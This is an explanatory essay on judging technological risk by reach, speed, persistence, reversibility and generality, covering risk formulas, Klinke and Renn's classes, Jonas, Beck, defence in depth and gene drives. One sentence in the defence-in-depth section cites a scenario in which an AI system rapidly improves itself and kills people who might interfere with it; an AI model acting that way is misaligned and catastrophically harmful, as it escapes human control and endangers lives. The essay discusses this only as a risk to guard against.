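# Scale, reach, speed and reversibility in judging the social risks of technology

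## What makes a technology's effects local or far-reaching?

Some technologies harm only people near where they are used or where they fail. Others harm people in many places at once, spread without further human effort, act too quickly for institutions to stop them, or cause irreparable damage. Researchers of technological risk treat these as separate properties because a technology may have one without the others. The distinction comes up in disputes over pesticides, dams and weapons, and more recently over artificial intelligence (AI), where people disagree about whether the rules for ordinary tools are enough.

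A kitchen knife has local effects, while a computer worm can have far-reaching ones. BBC News' *Majority of teen homicide victims killed by blade, says ONS* reports an official count of 262 knife homicides in England and Wales in 2023-24, of which 42%, or about 110, were committed with a kitchen knife. A knife works at arm's length, so each of those deaths needed its own attacker at the scene.

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer. Unlike a virus, it needs no other software to carry it, according to the FBI's history *The Morris Worm*. On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one from a machine at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Within 24 hours it had hit an estimated 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet.

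Reach is how many people, places and institutions an effect touches. A stabbing touches a victim, a family and perhaps a neighbourhood, while the worm touched Harvard, Princeton, NASA and a string of government laboratories. Intensity is how strongly the effect strikes each of them. A fatal stabbing is more intense than the worm, which destroyed no files and only slowed machines to a crawl. Scale is the total size of an effect and depends on both reach and intensity. The worm was a nuisance to each institution, but it hit so many on the same night that estimates of its total cost started at $100,000 and ran into the millions of dollars.

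Speed is how quickly an effect grows or spreads, judged against the time people need to notice it and respond. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The 1988 Morris worm, the internet’s first cyberattack* describes a computer scientist who saw the load on his machine rise a thousandfold within seconds. Morris soon realised that his program was copying itself faster than he had intended. He and a friend at Harvard sent out anonymous instructions for killing it, but the worm had clogged the network and the message got through too late. A knife wound takes less time, but it does not grow or make another person more likely to be harmed.

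Persistence is how long an effect lasts if nobody acts to end it. The worm kept reinfecting machines, so the slowdown would have continued until somebody removed the program. Reversibility is whether people can restore the earlier state, how long that takes and how much it costs. The worm's disruption was reversible, unlike a death from a stabbing. Livermore reconnected to the internet on Friday, two days after the release. Other organisations wiped their systems or stayed offline for as long as a week, and then went back to work.

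The last term, generality, is the number of different kinds of activity people use a technology for. A kitchen knife has low generality because people use it mainly for cutting. The worm had no use of its own, but it ran on machines that handled military work, university research and email, so it slowed all of these at once.

A technology is localised if a single use or failure affects a bounded place or group and does not spread by itself. Of the two examples, only the knife is localised, but the worm was not necessarily worse, because the knife did graver and more permanent damage to the people it affected. Some other fields use the words differently. The UN Guiding Principles Reporting Framework's *Severe Human Rights Impact*, a definition meant for companies, uses "scale" for the gravity of a harm and "scope" for the number of people it affects, which correspond to intensity and reach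 here.

### Why probability times damage is not enough

Engineers often express a risk as one number. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a textbook page, gives the formula for a single scenario as E(d) = p × d, where p is the probability of the event, usually per year, and d is the damage it would do. If the damage is measured in euros, the risk is in euros per year.

Very different risks can have the same expected death toll. Suppose one activity kills ten people every year, and another has a one-in-100,000 chance each year of killing a million. Both have an expected toll of ten deaths a year. After a few years of the first, the authorities have a record to learn from and can change the rules, but they have no such record for the second until it kills a million people.

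Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, made this objection from inside the engineering tradition. They found the phrase "probability times consequence" misleading and preferred "probability and consequence". They described risk analysis as answering three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answer is a list of triplets, each containing a scenario, its probability and its damage. An analyst can order the scenarios by severity and add up their probabilities from the worst one downwards to get a "risk curve", which shows the probability of suffering at least a given level of damage. Multiplying each scenario's probability by its damage and adding the results gives only the average of this curve. Kaplan and Garrick added that a single curve is not enough, because analysts are unsure where it lies and need a family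 of curves to express that uncertainty.

They also allowed damage to have several dimensions. One of their examples, from a hearing on transporting spent nuclear fuel by rail, is a table of the probabilities that at least a given number of people receive at least a given dose of radiation from a 1,000-mile shipment. The chance that at least one person receives 100,000 mr or more is about 4 in a million, and the chance that at least 1,000 people do is about 1.5 in 10 million. The table shows reach (the number of people) separately from intensity (the dose), which a single expected dose would have combined.

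Quantitative risk analysis can include reach, persistence and the other properties, either as further dimensions of damage or as part of each scenario's description. The problem arises at the last step, when the analyst reduces everything to one figure. Speed and reversibility are harder to add than reach because they depend on what people do once the event has begun. A flood that takes two days to arrive may kill far fewer people than one that carries as much water but arrives in ten minutes.

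Hohenemser, Kates and Slovic (1983), in *The nature of technological hazard*, went further and replaced the number with a profile. They scored each hazard on a set of physical, biological and social descriptors and called the result its "hazardousness".

### Two ways of sorting risks

A profile with many entries describes a hazard well but is awkward for setting priorities, and later writers looked for simpler groupings. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) describes a risk by its scope (the size of the group at risk), its intensity (how badly each member would suffer) and its probability. Its grid leaves out probability and has three levels of scope (personal, local and global) and two of intensity (endurable and terminal). People can recover from an endurable harm or cope with it, while a terminal harm destroys its targets or irreversibly cripples them in ways that radically reduce their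 chance of living the kind of life they aspire to.

At the personal level, Bostrom's example of an endurable harm is a stolen car, and his example of a terminal one is a fatal car crash. At the local level, his examples are a recession in one country (endurable) and a genocide (terminal). At the global level, he gives the thinning of the ozone layer as an endurable harm. He called global, terminal risks "existential risks", meaning those in which a bad outcome would end Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential.

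The grid shows clearly that a harm can affect everyone on Earth and still differ in kind from one that ends human history. But Bostrom's "intensity" includes reversibility, so a dreadful harm that passes counts as endurable. He accepted this openly, classing a world war fought with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade, as a global endurable risk because humanity could eventually recover. He noted that the same events could be terminal for many individuals and for persecuted groups. An event's place in the grid therefore depends on whose loss is counted. The grid also sorts outcomes, not technologies, as the two car examples show, and it does not account for speed.

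A fuller scheme came out of environmental policy. The German Advisory Council on Global Change, which goes by its German initials WBGU, set out to classify risks of worldwide importance in WBGU's *World in Transition* (1998). Ortwin Renn was a member of the council and Andreas Klinke a researcher there, and Klinke and Renn (1999), in *Prometheus Unbound*, presented the approach with eight criteria. The familiar pair, extent of damage and probability of occurrence, comes first. To these they added:

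- incertitude, the uncertainty that remains after experts have estimated the probabilities;
- ubiquity, the geographical spread of the damage;
- persistency, its extension in time;
- irreversibility, the impossibility of restoring the earlier state;
- delay effect, a long latency between the first event and the damage;
- potential of mobilisation, the conflict and distress that follow when people see their interests or values violated.

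Ubiquity is close in meaning to reach, and persistency to persistence. Delay matters for a similar reason to speed, though it may look like the opposite, because a harm that stays hidden for twenty years also leaves people little chance to respond before it is large. Speed itself is not among the eight, but it appears in the National Academies' *Appendix E*, a list of attributes for comparing risks, along with the number of people affected and the reversibility of effects.

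Eight criteria can be combined in a huge number of ways. Klinke and Renn kept six combinations, each extreme in at least one respect, and named them after figures in Greek myth. They include Damocles, who dined under a sword hung by a thread, and Cassandra, who foretold a defeat that nobody believed would come.

| Class | Probability | Damage | Distinguishing feature | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
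| Sword of Damocles | Low | High | Disaster is possible at any time but very unlikely | Dams |
| Cyclops | Uncertain | High | Experts can estimate only the size of the damage | Nuclear early-warning systems |
| Pythia | Uncertain | Uncertain | Experts can estimate neither quantity | Some uses of genetic engineering |
| Pandora's box | Uncertain | Uncertain | Damage is widespread, lasting and irreversible | Persistent organic pollutants |
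| Cassandra | High | High | Damage comes long after its cause | Human-caused climate change |
| Medusa | Low | Low | Public fear far exceeds expert estimates | Electromagnetic fields |

Klinke and Renn divided risks into normal, intermediate and intolerable areas. Normal risks have little statistical uncertainty and low catastrophic potential, and their consequences are reversible and neither widespread nor lasting. Probability times damage is a fair measure of these risks, and Klinke and Renn recommended ordinary risk-benefit analysis for them, in which a society adds up expected gains and losses and chooses the option with the better balance. They considered this method inadequate outside the normal area because it cannot exclude far-reaching bad surprises. For those risks they called for precaution, including new liability rules and containment strategies.

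Kaplan and Garrick had already answered an argument of this type. A critic of the Reactor Safety Study, an American assessment of nuclear power, had objected that any list of scenarios is incomplete and that the dangerous ones are those nobody has thought of. They agreed but denied that this counted against reactors, because an analysis of whatever a country built instead would have the same gap. This is a good reply to anyone who treats ignorance by itself as a reason for caution, but it is weaker when the alternatives differ in reach and reversibility. A chemical that breaks down in a week and one that stays in the environment for generations may both have unexpected effects, but those of the first end soon after people stop using it, while those of the second can continue.

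Klinke and Renn classed the probability and damage of Damocles risks, such as dam failure, as known. The case against using plain risk-benefit analysis for a dam therefore has to rest on the size of the possible loss, rather than on ignorance of its probability or extent.

### One use, all uses and a shared failure

Klinke and Renn (2006), in *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance*, deliberately left cars out of the six classes, along with other technologies whose accidents each do limited damage but claim many victims in total because the technology is everywhere. But Kates (1986), in *Managing Technological Hazards*, drawing on his work with Hohenemser and Slovic, classed motor vehicles as extremely hazardous because of their persistent and ubiquitous capacity to inflict harm. These judgements are compatible, since Klinke and Renn were considering the damage from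 a single crash, while Kates was considering the harm from all traffic.

Much of the confusion over whether a technology is "local" comes from the word "effect", which can refer to what happens when one person uses the technology once. In that sense, a rifle is local because a bullet hits only people within range and the harm stops when the shooting does.

A technology's reach can also refer to the sum of all its uses. Small Arms Survey's *Global Firearms Holdings* estimates that there were more than one billion firearms in the world in 2017, of which civilians held 857 million, up from 650 million in 2006. Rifles are only part of that total, but a stock of that size is not local in any useful sense. It can change how people police cities, fight civil wars and settle quarrels in very different places. The harm still comes from a great many separate acts by separate people, and no single decision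 can set off the whole stock or withdraw it.

Finally, the word can refer to correlated failure, in which many units fail together because of a common cause, such as shared software. The Morris worm attacked computers that ran a particular version of Unix, and it could cross the country because so many institutions used that version. At Livermore, about 700 of the 825 unclassified computers ran some form of Unix, but only six were infected, because the laboratory had early warning and decided in the small hours to cut its connections. Rifles carry little comparable risk, since a single flaw will not make a billion of them fire on the same morning.

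Two technologies with the same expected number of failures can pose very different risks, depending on whether those failures are independent or shared. If a million devices each have a one-in-1,000 chance of failing in a given year, the expected number of failures is 1,000. If the devices fail independently, the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread around the average) is about 32, so nearly every year brings between 900 and 1,100 failures, and a repair service can plan for them. If instead all the devices share one flaw and can fail only through it, the expected number is still 1,000 a year, but nothing fails in 999 years out of 1,000. In the remaining year all million fail at once, and no repair service keeps enough spares to replace them. One year's figures are enough to estimate the danger quite well when failures are independent, but even a long run of years without failures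 is poor evidence of safety when the devices share a flaw.

### Six technologies compared

Any comparison of technologies has to specify which of these effects it describes and separate hazard from risk. Kaplan and Garrick define a hazard as a source of danger, while risk includes the likelihood that the danger turns into actual loss. The ocean is the same hazard to everyone, but crossing it in a rowboat is much riskier than crossing it in a liner. The table below rates hazards by what one serious event would do, leaving aside how likely the event is and what safeguards are in place. The ratings are rough judgements.

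| Technology and event | Reach | Intensity | Scale | Speed | Persistence | Reversibility | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen knife: one stabbing | One or a few people | Up to death | Small | Instant, with no growth | Up to lifelong for the victim | None after a death | Low: cutting |
| Rifle: one shooting | People within range | Up to death | Small to moderate | Seconds, ending with the shooter | Up to lifelong for victims | None after a death | Low: hunting, sport, fighting |
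| Dam: one collapse | The valley below | Up to death, loss of homes | Large but bounded | Minutes to hours | Water drains away, losses remain | Buildings yes, lives no | Fairly low: power, water, flood control |
| Persistent pollutant: release of one substance | Potentially worldwide | Often uncertain for each person | Potentially large | Slow, but often ahead of detection | Very long | Very low | Low: a few industrial or farm uses |
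| Nuclear arsenal: full use | Several countries, perhaps all | Up to death | Extreme | Minutes to hours | Years or longer | None for the dead, doubtful for societies | Very low: deterrence and war |
| Widely used AI model: one flaw in every copy | All users and the people they serve | Trivial to severe, by task | Uncertain, potentially large | As fast as people use it | Until someone replaces the model | High for the model, mixed for its effects | Very high |

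The knife and the rifle have nearly the same profile because both need a person to direct every act of harm; the rifle mainly adds distance and rate of fire. The harm from a dam collapse is localised but can be large. A collapse can destroy every town in a valley, and in Bostrom's terms it could be terminal for those towns, but the water runs downhill and stops, so people in the next valley are safe and can send help.

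The pollutant is the opposite in nearly every respect. It may do little harm to any one person in a given year, and it takes a long time to spread. But Klinke and Renn observed that people often discover such damage only after the substance has spread everywhere. By then nobody can collect it. Its spread is therefore fast compared with the time people need to notice and respond, which is the comparison that matters.

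Like the world's rifles, a nuclear arsenal is a stock of weapons, but one chain of command controls it, so a government can use all of it in a single act.

The AI model is the hardest of the six to place. All its copies use the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds, so they share the same flaws. People also use one model for programming, medical questions, schoolwork and customer service. The same flaw can be harmless in one setting and serious in another, so a single rating for intensity would be misleadingly precise. Reversibility depends on who holds the copies. A company that runs a model on its own computers can replace it for every user at once, which no maker of knives or pesticides can do with goods already sold. But it cannot replace copies that others have downloaded, and replacing the model does not undo the effects of advice that people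 have already followed.

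## Is a powerful technology still just a tool?

Rating a technology by its reach or persistence treats these as properties of the technology itself. A common objection, which philosophers call the neutrality thesis, is that technology has no moral character of its own, so only the people who use it deserve praise or blame. The National Rifle Association's version is the slogan "Guns don't kill people, people kill people". In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, Miller (2021) reports that most academic philosophers of technology reject the thesis, but that it remains common among the public and developers.

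The philosopher Joseph Pitt defended the thesis at length in 2014. In Miller's reconstruction, Pitt argues that if an artefact contained values, people could observe them there, and they cannot. He concludes that artefacts either contain no values or contain them only in the trivial sense that builders, like everyone else, make choices that reflect their values. Pitt imagines inspecting the plans of a road bridge, which show heights and depths but no number that anyone could identify as the designer's prejudice. People also attach different values to the same object. A university president may see a football stadium as a source of prestige, while the players see it as a route to a professional career.

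Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, replies that a bridge has a function as well as bricks and pavement. Historians and engineers can discover such functions from evidence, much as biologists discover what a heart is for. If the evidence shows that someone built a bench with spikes to stop homeless people sleeping on it, it also shows what values went into the bench.

Pitt also worries that people will blame machines to escape blame themselves. Miller answers that people can escape blame just as well by calling technology neutral. Arms dealers say that they only supply neutral tools, and Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister, claimed to have dealt only with technical matters. *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts*, published in the Brazilian journal *Philósophos*, makes a similar complaint, that people use the neutrality thesis to argue that nobody should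 stop the creation of new artefacts because any harm is the users' fault.

### Harm that nobody intended

The political theorist Langdon Winner had attacked the neutrality view decades before Pitt defended it. *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980) is best known for its example of some two hundred low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, New York. Some had as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb, too low for the twelve-foot buses. Relying on a biography by Robert Caro, Winner wrote that the planner Robert Moses had kept the bridges low so that poor and Black people, who mostly travelled by bus, could not easily reach the park at Jones Beach.

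Other scholars have since disputed the story. Heyndels points out that even an imaginary bridge of this kind would refute Pitt's claim that artefacts can never embody values. The logic is fair, but an imaginary bridge is not evidence of what real technologies do. And if the story is true, somebody intended harm, which is fairly easy to reconcile with the slogan about guns.

Winner's example of the tomato harvester is more useful here because nobody seems to have meant any harm by it. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that cuts the plants, shakes the fruit loose and, in later models, sorts it electronically. It saved growers about five to seven dollars a ton over picking by hand, but each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use one profitably. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, although total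 production rose. By the late 1970s the machines had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Two researchers who studied the controversy concluded that the developers had not wanted to concentrate the industry.

A defender of neutrality can answer that the harvester did not cause any of this alone. The university chose to develop it, growers chose to buy it, and some other arrangement might have let small farms share machines. Winner accepts much of this. He classed the harvester among technologies that people could have designed or arranged differently. He made a stronger claim only about a few others, such as the atom bomb, which he thought requires a strict chain of command under any government. Still, the defender's answer moves responsibility to a university, a market and a pattern of farm ownership, none of which is a user with bad intentions.

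The philosopher David Morrow explains how this can happen without anyone intending harm. In an account published by the IEET, an institute for technology ethics, he argues that technologies make some options easier and others harder, and so make some collective action problems more likely. In such problems, everyone acts sensibly but the combined result is bad. In fishing, for example, sonar makes it easy for a trawler to find the last large shoals, and each crew wants only a decent catch. Canada closed its northern cod fishery in 1992 after the stock collapsed, and did not reopen it commercially until 2024.

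Artefacts can also go on affecting what people can do after their makers have gone, without anyone renewing the original decision. Winner observed that societies have the most choice about a technology when they first introduce it, before investment and habit fix it in place. Miller gives the New York subway as an example. Its builders could have made it accessible to disabled people, but doing so now would mean digging much of it up. In 2016 the United States still controlled its nuclear weapons with 1970s computers that used eight-inch floppy disks.

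Even if Pitt is right that no artefact contains a value, it does not follow that society should deal with bad users and leave technology alone. That conclusion also assumes that serious harm comes from people who mean harm or are careless. This is roughly true of kitchen knives, false of the harvester and doubtful for the trawler. It is only partly true of the Morris worm, whose author wanted it to spread, but not as fast as it did. People can observe the properties that make the assumption fail. Nobody can measure prejudice in a bridge, but a chemist can measure how long a pesticide lasts in soil, and an engineer can count the computers that run the same software.

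### Jonas's argument

Hans Jonas, a German-born American philosopher, held that people had once been right to treat most technology as morally neutral but could no longer do so. He first presented the argument in a Los Angeles lecture, *Technology and Responsibility* (Jonas, 1972), and developed it into a full theory in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984.

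Jonas begins with a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone*, a Greek tragedy of the fifth century BC. It praises humans for crossing the sea, netting fish and ploughing the earth year after year, yet it calls the earth deathless and unwearied. Jonas takes this as typical of how people used to see their powers. They could build and ruin cities, but they assumed the sea would always hold more fish. Work on the non-human world, apart from medicine, therefore raised no moral questions, and ethics dealt with how people treated one another.

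Jonas then argues that older moral rules assumed effects close to the act in space and time. "Love thy neighbor as thyself" concerns someone alive now whom the agent can meet. Following such rules also required little knowledge. The eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant thought that a person of ordinary intelligence could work out what duty required without any science. Nobody held people responsible for the distant, unintended results of a well-meant, carefully considered act.

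Jonas argues that modern technology breaks these assumptions. Its effects spread across the planet and far into the future, and many are irreversible. They also accumulate. Each act adds to the effects of earlier ones, so later people face a situation that earlier people never faced, and experience becomes a poor guide. A farmer who sprays one field learns something about that field, but little about a river basin where thousands of farmers have sprayed for thirty years.

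Jonas next argues that if people are responsible for distant effects, they have a duty to find out what those effects will be. But the ability to predict, he says, lags behind the technical ability to act. He concludes that people must admit their ignorance and treat it as a reason for restraint, which he calls second best to wisdom.

Jonas therefore proposed a new imperative, that the effects of an action must be "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". He addressed it to public policy rather than private conduct. He thought Kant's test, whether one could consistently will that everybody act in the same way, could not produce this imperative, because one can want a good life now, even if it leads to humanity's later extinction, without contradicting oneself. He also doubted that elected governments would follow it, since they answer to living people and "the unborn are powerless".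 According to the Claremont Review of Books, Jonas considered in his book whether central planning might help communist states do better, but found that in practice they were just as attached to growth and technology.

Jonas's account of why humanity should continue at all is the most contested part of his theory. He argued that living things strive to go on existing, that this striving is a good in itself, and that whoever has power over something good and vulnerable has a duty to care for it. His model for this duty is a parent with a newborn child. Bertrand Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, judges that Jonas needed a purely rational metaphysics to support this argument and did not really succeed in establishing one.

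Much of Jonas's argument doesn't depend on his metaphysics. An ordinary rule against injuring others already covers a factory that poisons people two hundred miles downstream, or people born forty years later. Applying the rule to these cases requires better science, but hardly a new ethics. Jonas's case for a new ethics is stronger when the question is whether there should be any future people, because an act that prevents them from existing may leave nobody to be injured.

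### Beck on hazards without limits

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck reached a similar conclusion by studying institutions. His *Risk Society* appeared in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl nuclear accident. Beck argued that industrial societies had learned to manage accidents by treating them as limited events. When a boiler explodes in a factory, investigators find the cause, and an insurer that has collected premiums from many factories pays the victims. He argued that nuclear, chemical and genetic hazards are not limited in this way. They cross borders, they may harm people not yet born, and victims often cannot prove who caused the damage. Fallout from Chernobyl fell on the hills of Wales and Cumbria, and the British government did not lift the last restrictions on sheep there until 2012.

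Beck took the lack of full private insurance as a practical sign that a hazard had outgrown the old system. This is partly right, because insurers rely on losses being mostly independent and so avoid hazards that could strike all their customers together. In 1957 the United States capped the liability of nuclear operators because private companies would not cover the whole risk. But insurers also exclude wars, and often floods, which are much older than industrial society. A refusal to insure shows that losses could be large, correlated or hard to price, but not which of these applies.

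### Were earlier technologies really local?

Jonas says that human inroads into nature were superficial "as seen by himself", meaning by the people of the time, but he also says that the effective range of action really was small. The historical record counts against the second claim.

Between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, most of the world's largest land animals died out. Researchers still disagree about how much hunters and a changing climate each contributed. The human role is clearer in New Zealand. Polynesian settlers arrived there around 1300 with stone tools, fire and dogs, and within roughly two centuries all nine species of moa, a flightless bird, were extinct. Farming, which began more than 10,000 years ago, now occupies nearly half of the world's habitable land.

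The widest of these early changes followed Columbus's first voyage in 1492. European ships carried smallpox and measles to the Americas, where people had no immunity. Estimates vary widely, but many historians think the population fell by about nine-tenths in little more than a century. Ships also brought maize and potatoes to Europe, and the crops spread from there to Africa and Asia. The historian Alfred Crosby named these transfers the Columbian exchange in a 1972 book. Printing did not kill people directly, but by 1500, about fifty years after Johannes Gutenberg began printing in Mainz, printers were working in more than 200 European towns, and no church or king could have returned Europe to handwritten books.

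Irreversible effects on a continental or even global scale are therefore much older than modern technology. Jonas's claim about belief still mostly holds, but there are exceptions. About eighty years after the *Antigone*, Plato compared the land around Athens to the bones of a wasted body, with its soil washed away and its hills stripped of timber, though he blamed floods for the lost soil. If people's powers were always greater than their ethics assumed, the old ethics was always inadequate. That may strengthen the case for wider duties, but modern technology would no longer be the reason for them.

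A defender of Jonas can concede the history and say that one decision can now affect more of the world, and more quickly, than before. This argument works very well for nuclear weapons. Nobody before the twentieth century could give an order that would kill people on several continents the same day. The Columbian exchange began with a royal decision to pay for one voyage, but its effects depended on thousands of later voyages and took generations.

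The reply works less well for ecological damage, which was Jonas's leading example. No single decision warms the climate, and Jonas wrote that the aggregate matters here, "not the individual doer or deed", so only the part of the reply about time helps. That part is sound, since the carbon dioxide in the air has risen by about half since the eighteenth century, with most of the rise since 1960. But speed is a matter of degree, and it does not divide ancient from modern technology cleanly. A bicycle is modern, yet its effects are as local as a plough's. The reply therefore supports judging each technology by its own reach and speed, which is a more modest conclusion than Jonas wanted.

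He briefly mentions another defence, that duties to the distant future arose with "our novel powers and range of prescience". The moa hunters could not survey the birds across both main islands, while a government that approves a coal plant today has a fair idea of what the emissions will do. On this view, what is new is that people know enough to be held responsible. This is probably the better defence, but it is hard to reconcile with his claim that our ability to predict lags behind our power to act, because the more people can foresee, the less they can appeal to ignorance as a reason for restraint.

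### When the worse forecast wins

Jonas's book turned restraint into a rule, which Guillaume describes as listening to the forecast that warns of catastrophe when forecasts disagree. In Jonas's wider method, which he called a "heuristics of fear", people should use forecasts to picture a possible disaster vividly enough to be moved by it, and so discover what they most need to protect. *Life and the Ethics of Responsibility*, from the Center for Humans and Nature, gives one of his reasons, which is that people recognise a great evil more easily than they can agree on the highest good. He also thought it unfair to mock people who had warned of a disaster that never came, because the warning might have prevented it.

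Critics object that such a rule can forbid very beneficial changes. Somebody can make a frightening forecast about almost any large innovation, and there may be an equally serious one about refusing it. In 1898 the British chemist William Crookes warned that the world would run short of wheat within decades unless chemists learned to make fertiliser from nitrogen in the air. German chemists later did so, and the process now helps to feed roughly half of humanity. It also supplied explosives for two world wars, and fertiliser running off fields has created oxygen-starved zones in coastal seas. An official in 1900 trying to heed the worse forecast would have had to choose between famine and the dangers of the new chemistry, and the rule provides no method for making that choice.

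Jonas limited the rule. The Claremont Review quotes his principle that nobody may gamble with "the existence or essence of man as a whole", so a forecast of ordinary losses, even heavy ones, would not trigger it. This partly answers the objection, since few innovations plausibly threaten human existence. But "essence" is much harder to limit. In the 1972 lecture, Jonas asked whether greatly extending human life would harm the species by leaving fewer young people in the world. He denied that he was making a prediction, but if such a worry counts as a threat to the essence of humanity, the rule could block a treatment for people who are dying now. The same review questions whether people should take their standards for living well "simply from the extreme threats" they face.

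To be usable, the rule would need a test of which forecasts are credible enough to count, applied to the consequences of refusing a technology as well as those of adopting it. Formal arguments for precaution are attempts to supply one. A government can sometimes wait for better evidence too, but Crookes's warning shows that there may also be a forecast of catastrophe if it waits.

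## How does a local event become a worldwide one?

A forecast of worldwide harm is more credible if it explains how the harm would spread from its starting point to the rest of the world. Most harms never spread that far. When a crop fails in one region, people there may starve, but farmers elsewhere still bring in a harvest. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg asked why a few harmful processes could spread much further. They were writing about human extinction, but much of their answer also applies to smaller disasters, such as thousands of companies being unable to start their computers one morning.

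Defences against catastrophe can be divided into three layers. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from happening, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience lets enough people survive a global catastrophe to rebuild. A harm gets past the response layer if it is already enormous when people can first react, or if it grows enormously after that.

### Three routes to a global scale

The damage from a big asteroid would be too large to contain from the moment of impact, so only earlier preparations, such as deflecting the asteroid or storing food, could help.

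Other harms begin small and become enormous in one or very few steps, through a point of leverage. Some of these points occur in nature, where the extinction of a key species can bring down a whole ecosystem. But Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think they are more common in technological and social systems, because people design many of these to concentrate power or control. A few people linked to a nuclear chain of command could start a war between continents. Others would have few chances to intervene, but blocking even one step could prevent nearly all the harm, so such points are worth finding in advance.

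A cascade grows through many steps, none of them huge. In an epidemic, for example, each patient infects a few more people. Except in escalating wars, cascades usually continue without anyone deciding to pass the harm on. They tend to leave more chances to respond, though fewer if the early stages are hard to see or the harm makes it difficult for people to cooperate. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also warn that a response plan has to survive the event it is meant for, so a plan for a power cut should not be kept on a computer. Robert Morris's instructions for killing his worm did not meet this requirement.

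Whether an event counts as leverage or a cascade depends on how finely one divides it into steps. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues class a conventional war that turns nuclear as leverage, because nuclear weapons multiply the damage so sharply, but the escalation that leads there looks more like a cascade. They also class a scenario in which an AI system rapidly improves itself and then kills people who might interfere with it as leverage if a single algorithmic advance sets it off, but say it could instead be a fast cascade. This weakness is tolerable in a scheme meant to show where people could intervene, since a long chain of events may well have both a slow stretch and a sudden jump.

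### The probability of getting past every defence

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues express the three layers as a formula:

p = c × g × e

Here p is the probability that a given risk causes human extinction by some date, such as 2100. The first factor, c, is the probability that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe. Given such a catastrophe, g is the probability that it gets past the response and becomes global. Given a global catastrophe, e is the probability that it ends in extinction.

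Suppose c is 0.1, g is 0.1 and e is 0.01. Then p is 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. The table shows what happens when one factor changes.

| Change | c | g | e | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Halve c | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.00005 |
| Halve g | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.00005 |
| Halve e | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.00005 |
| Subtract 0.005 from c | 0.095 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.000095 |

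Because the factors are multiplied together, halving any one of them halves the total risk. Subtracting the same amount from different factors has unequal effects. Taking 0.005 off e halves the risk, while taking 0.005 off c reduces it by only a twentieth. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise asking which factor a given budget can halve the most times. A factor close to 1 is usually a poor choice. For example, a catastrophe caused by a large asteroid would almost certainly be global, so money spent on lowering g would be largely wasted. When each layer has a fair chance of working, they recommend spending on all three, since the cheap improvements to any one soon run out.

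This calculation is valid only if changing one factor leaves the others unchanged, which may not be true. Suppose half of the catastrophes behind c are easy to contain and become global 2% of the time, while the other half do so 18% of the time, so that g still averages 0.1. A prevention programme that eliminated only the easy half would cut c to 0.05, but g would rise to 0.18 for the rest, and p would fall by only a tenth. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they left out interactions between the layers, and give the example that travel restrictions in a pandemic might slow research on a treatment.

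### What carries the harm

The middle factor, g, depends partly on how a harm travels. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) sorts disasters by which critical system fails, how the failure spreads around the world and why people do not prevent it. It lists several "global spread mechanisms". A large enough asteroid has a direct global effect. Air and water carry dust and toxins over long distances. Replicators, unlike dust and toxins, multiply, and they may be biological (a virus), digital (a computer worm) or cultural (an ideology or a viral video). Human networks, such as airline routes and the internet, carry people, goods and data, along with any harms that come with them.

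The mechanisms that spread a local event can combine. A virus that infects several species of fish can multiply in one bay, but ocean currents could carry it much further and faster. A bacterium in an airport is more dangerous than the same bacterium in an isolated village.

Avin and colleagues' scheme also groups disasters with very different causes. An asteroid impact, a huge volcanic eruption and a nuclear war could all block sunlight and ruin harvests, so a way to produce food without sunlight would help after any of them. An analyst who studied each hazard separately could easily undervalue research into producing food this way.

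### Self-replication and gene drives

A gene drive is a biological replicator that people would build deliberately. An animal that inherits an ordinary gene from only one parent passes it to about half of its offspring. If the gene neither helps nor harms the animal, its share of the population stays roughly constant, so releasing a few modified mosquitoes changes very little. An animal with a gene drive passes it to more than half of its offspring.

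The best-known kind of gene drive uses CRISPR, a gene-editing tool. The drive contains instructions for a protein that cuts DNA at a chosen place. In the cells that produce eggs and sperm, this protein cuts the matching chromosome from the other parent, which lacks the drive at that place. The cell repairs the cut using the chromosome with the drive as a template, which copies the drive across. Both chromosomes now have it, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. Researchers hope to use drives against malaria, either by making mosquitoes unable to carry the parasite or by reducing the number of mosquitoes.

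A simple model shows how fast this could work. Let q be the drive's share of all the copies of that piece of DNA in the population, and let h be the fraction of ordinary copies that the drive successfully converts in animals with one of each. If animals mate at random and the drive does them no harm, the share in the next generation is

q + h × q × (1 − q)

With perfect conversion (h = 1) and a starting share of 1%, the share reaches about 47% after six generations and more than 99% after nine. Many mosquitoes in warm climates produce nine generations within a year. An ordinary gene released in the same numbers would still be at about 1%.

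Natural selection is a weaker barrier to a gene drive than to most genes made in a laboratory. While a drive is rare, its share of the population's genes grows by a factor of about (1 + h) × (1 − s) in each generation, where h is the fraction of normal gene copies that the drive converts in carriers with one copy of each, and s is the fraction of offspring that carriers lose because of the drive. If h is 0.9, the drive can spread as long as carriers lose less than about 47% of their offspring. An ordinary gene tends to become rarer if it reduces its carriers' offspring even slightly.

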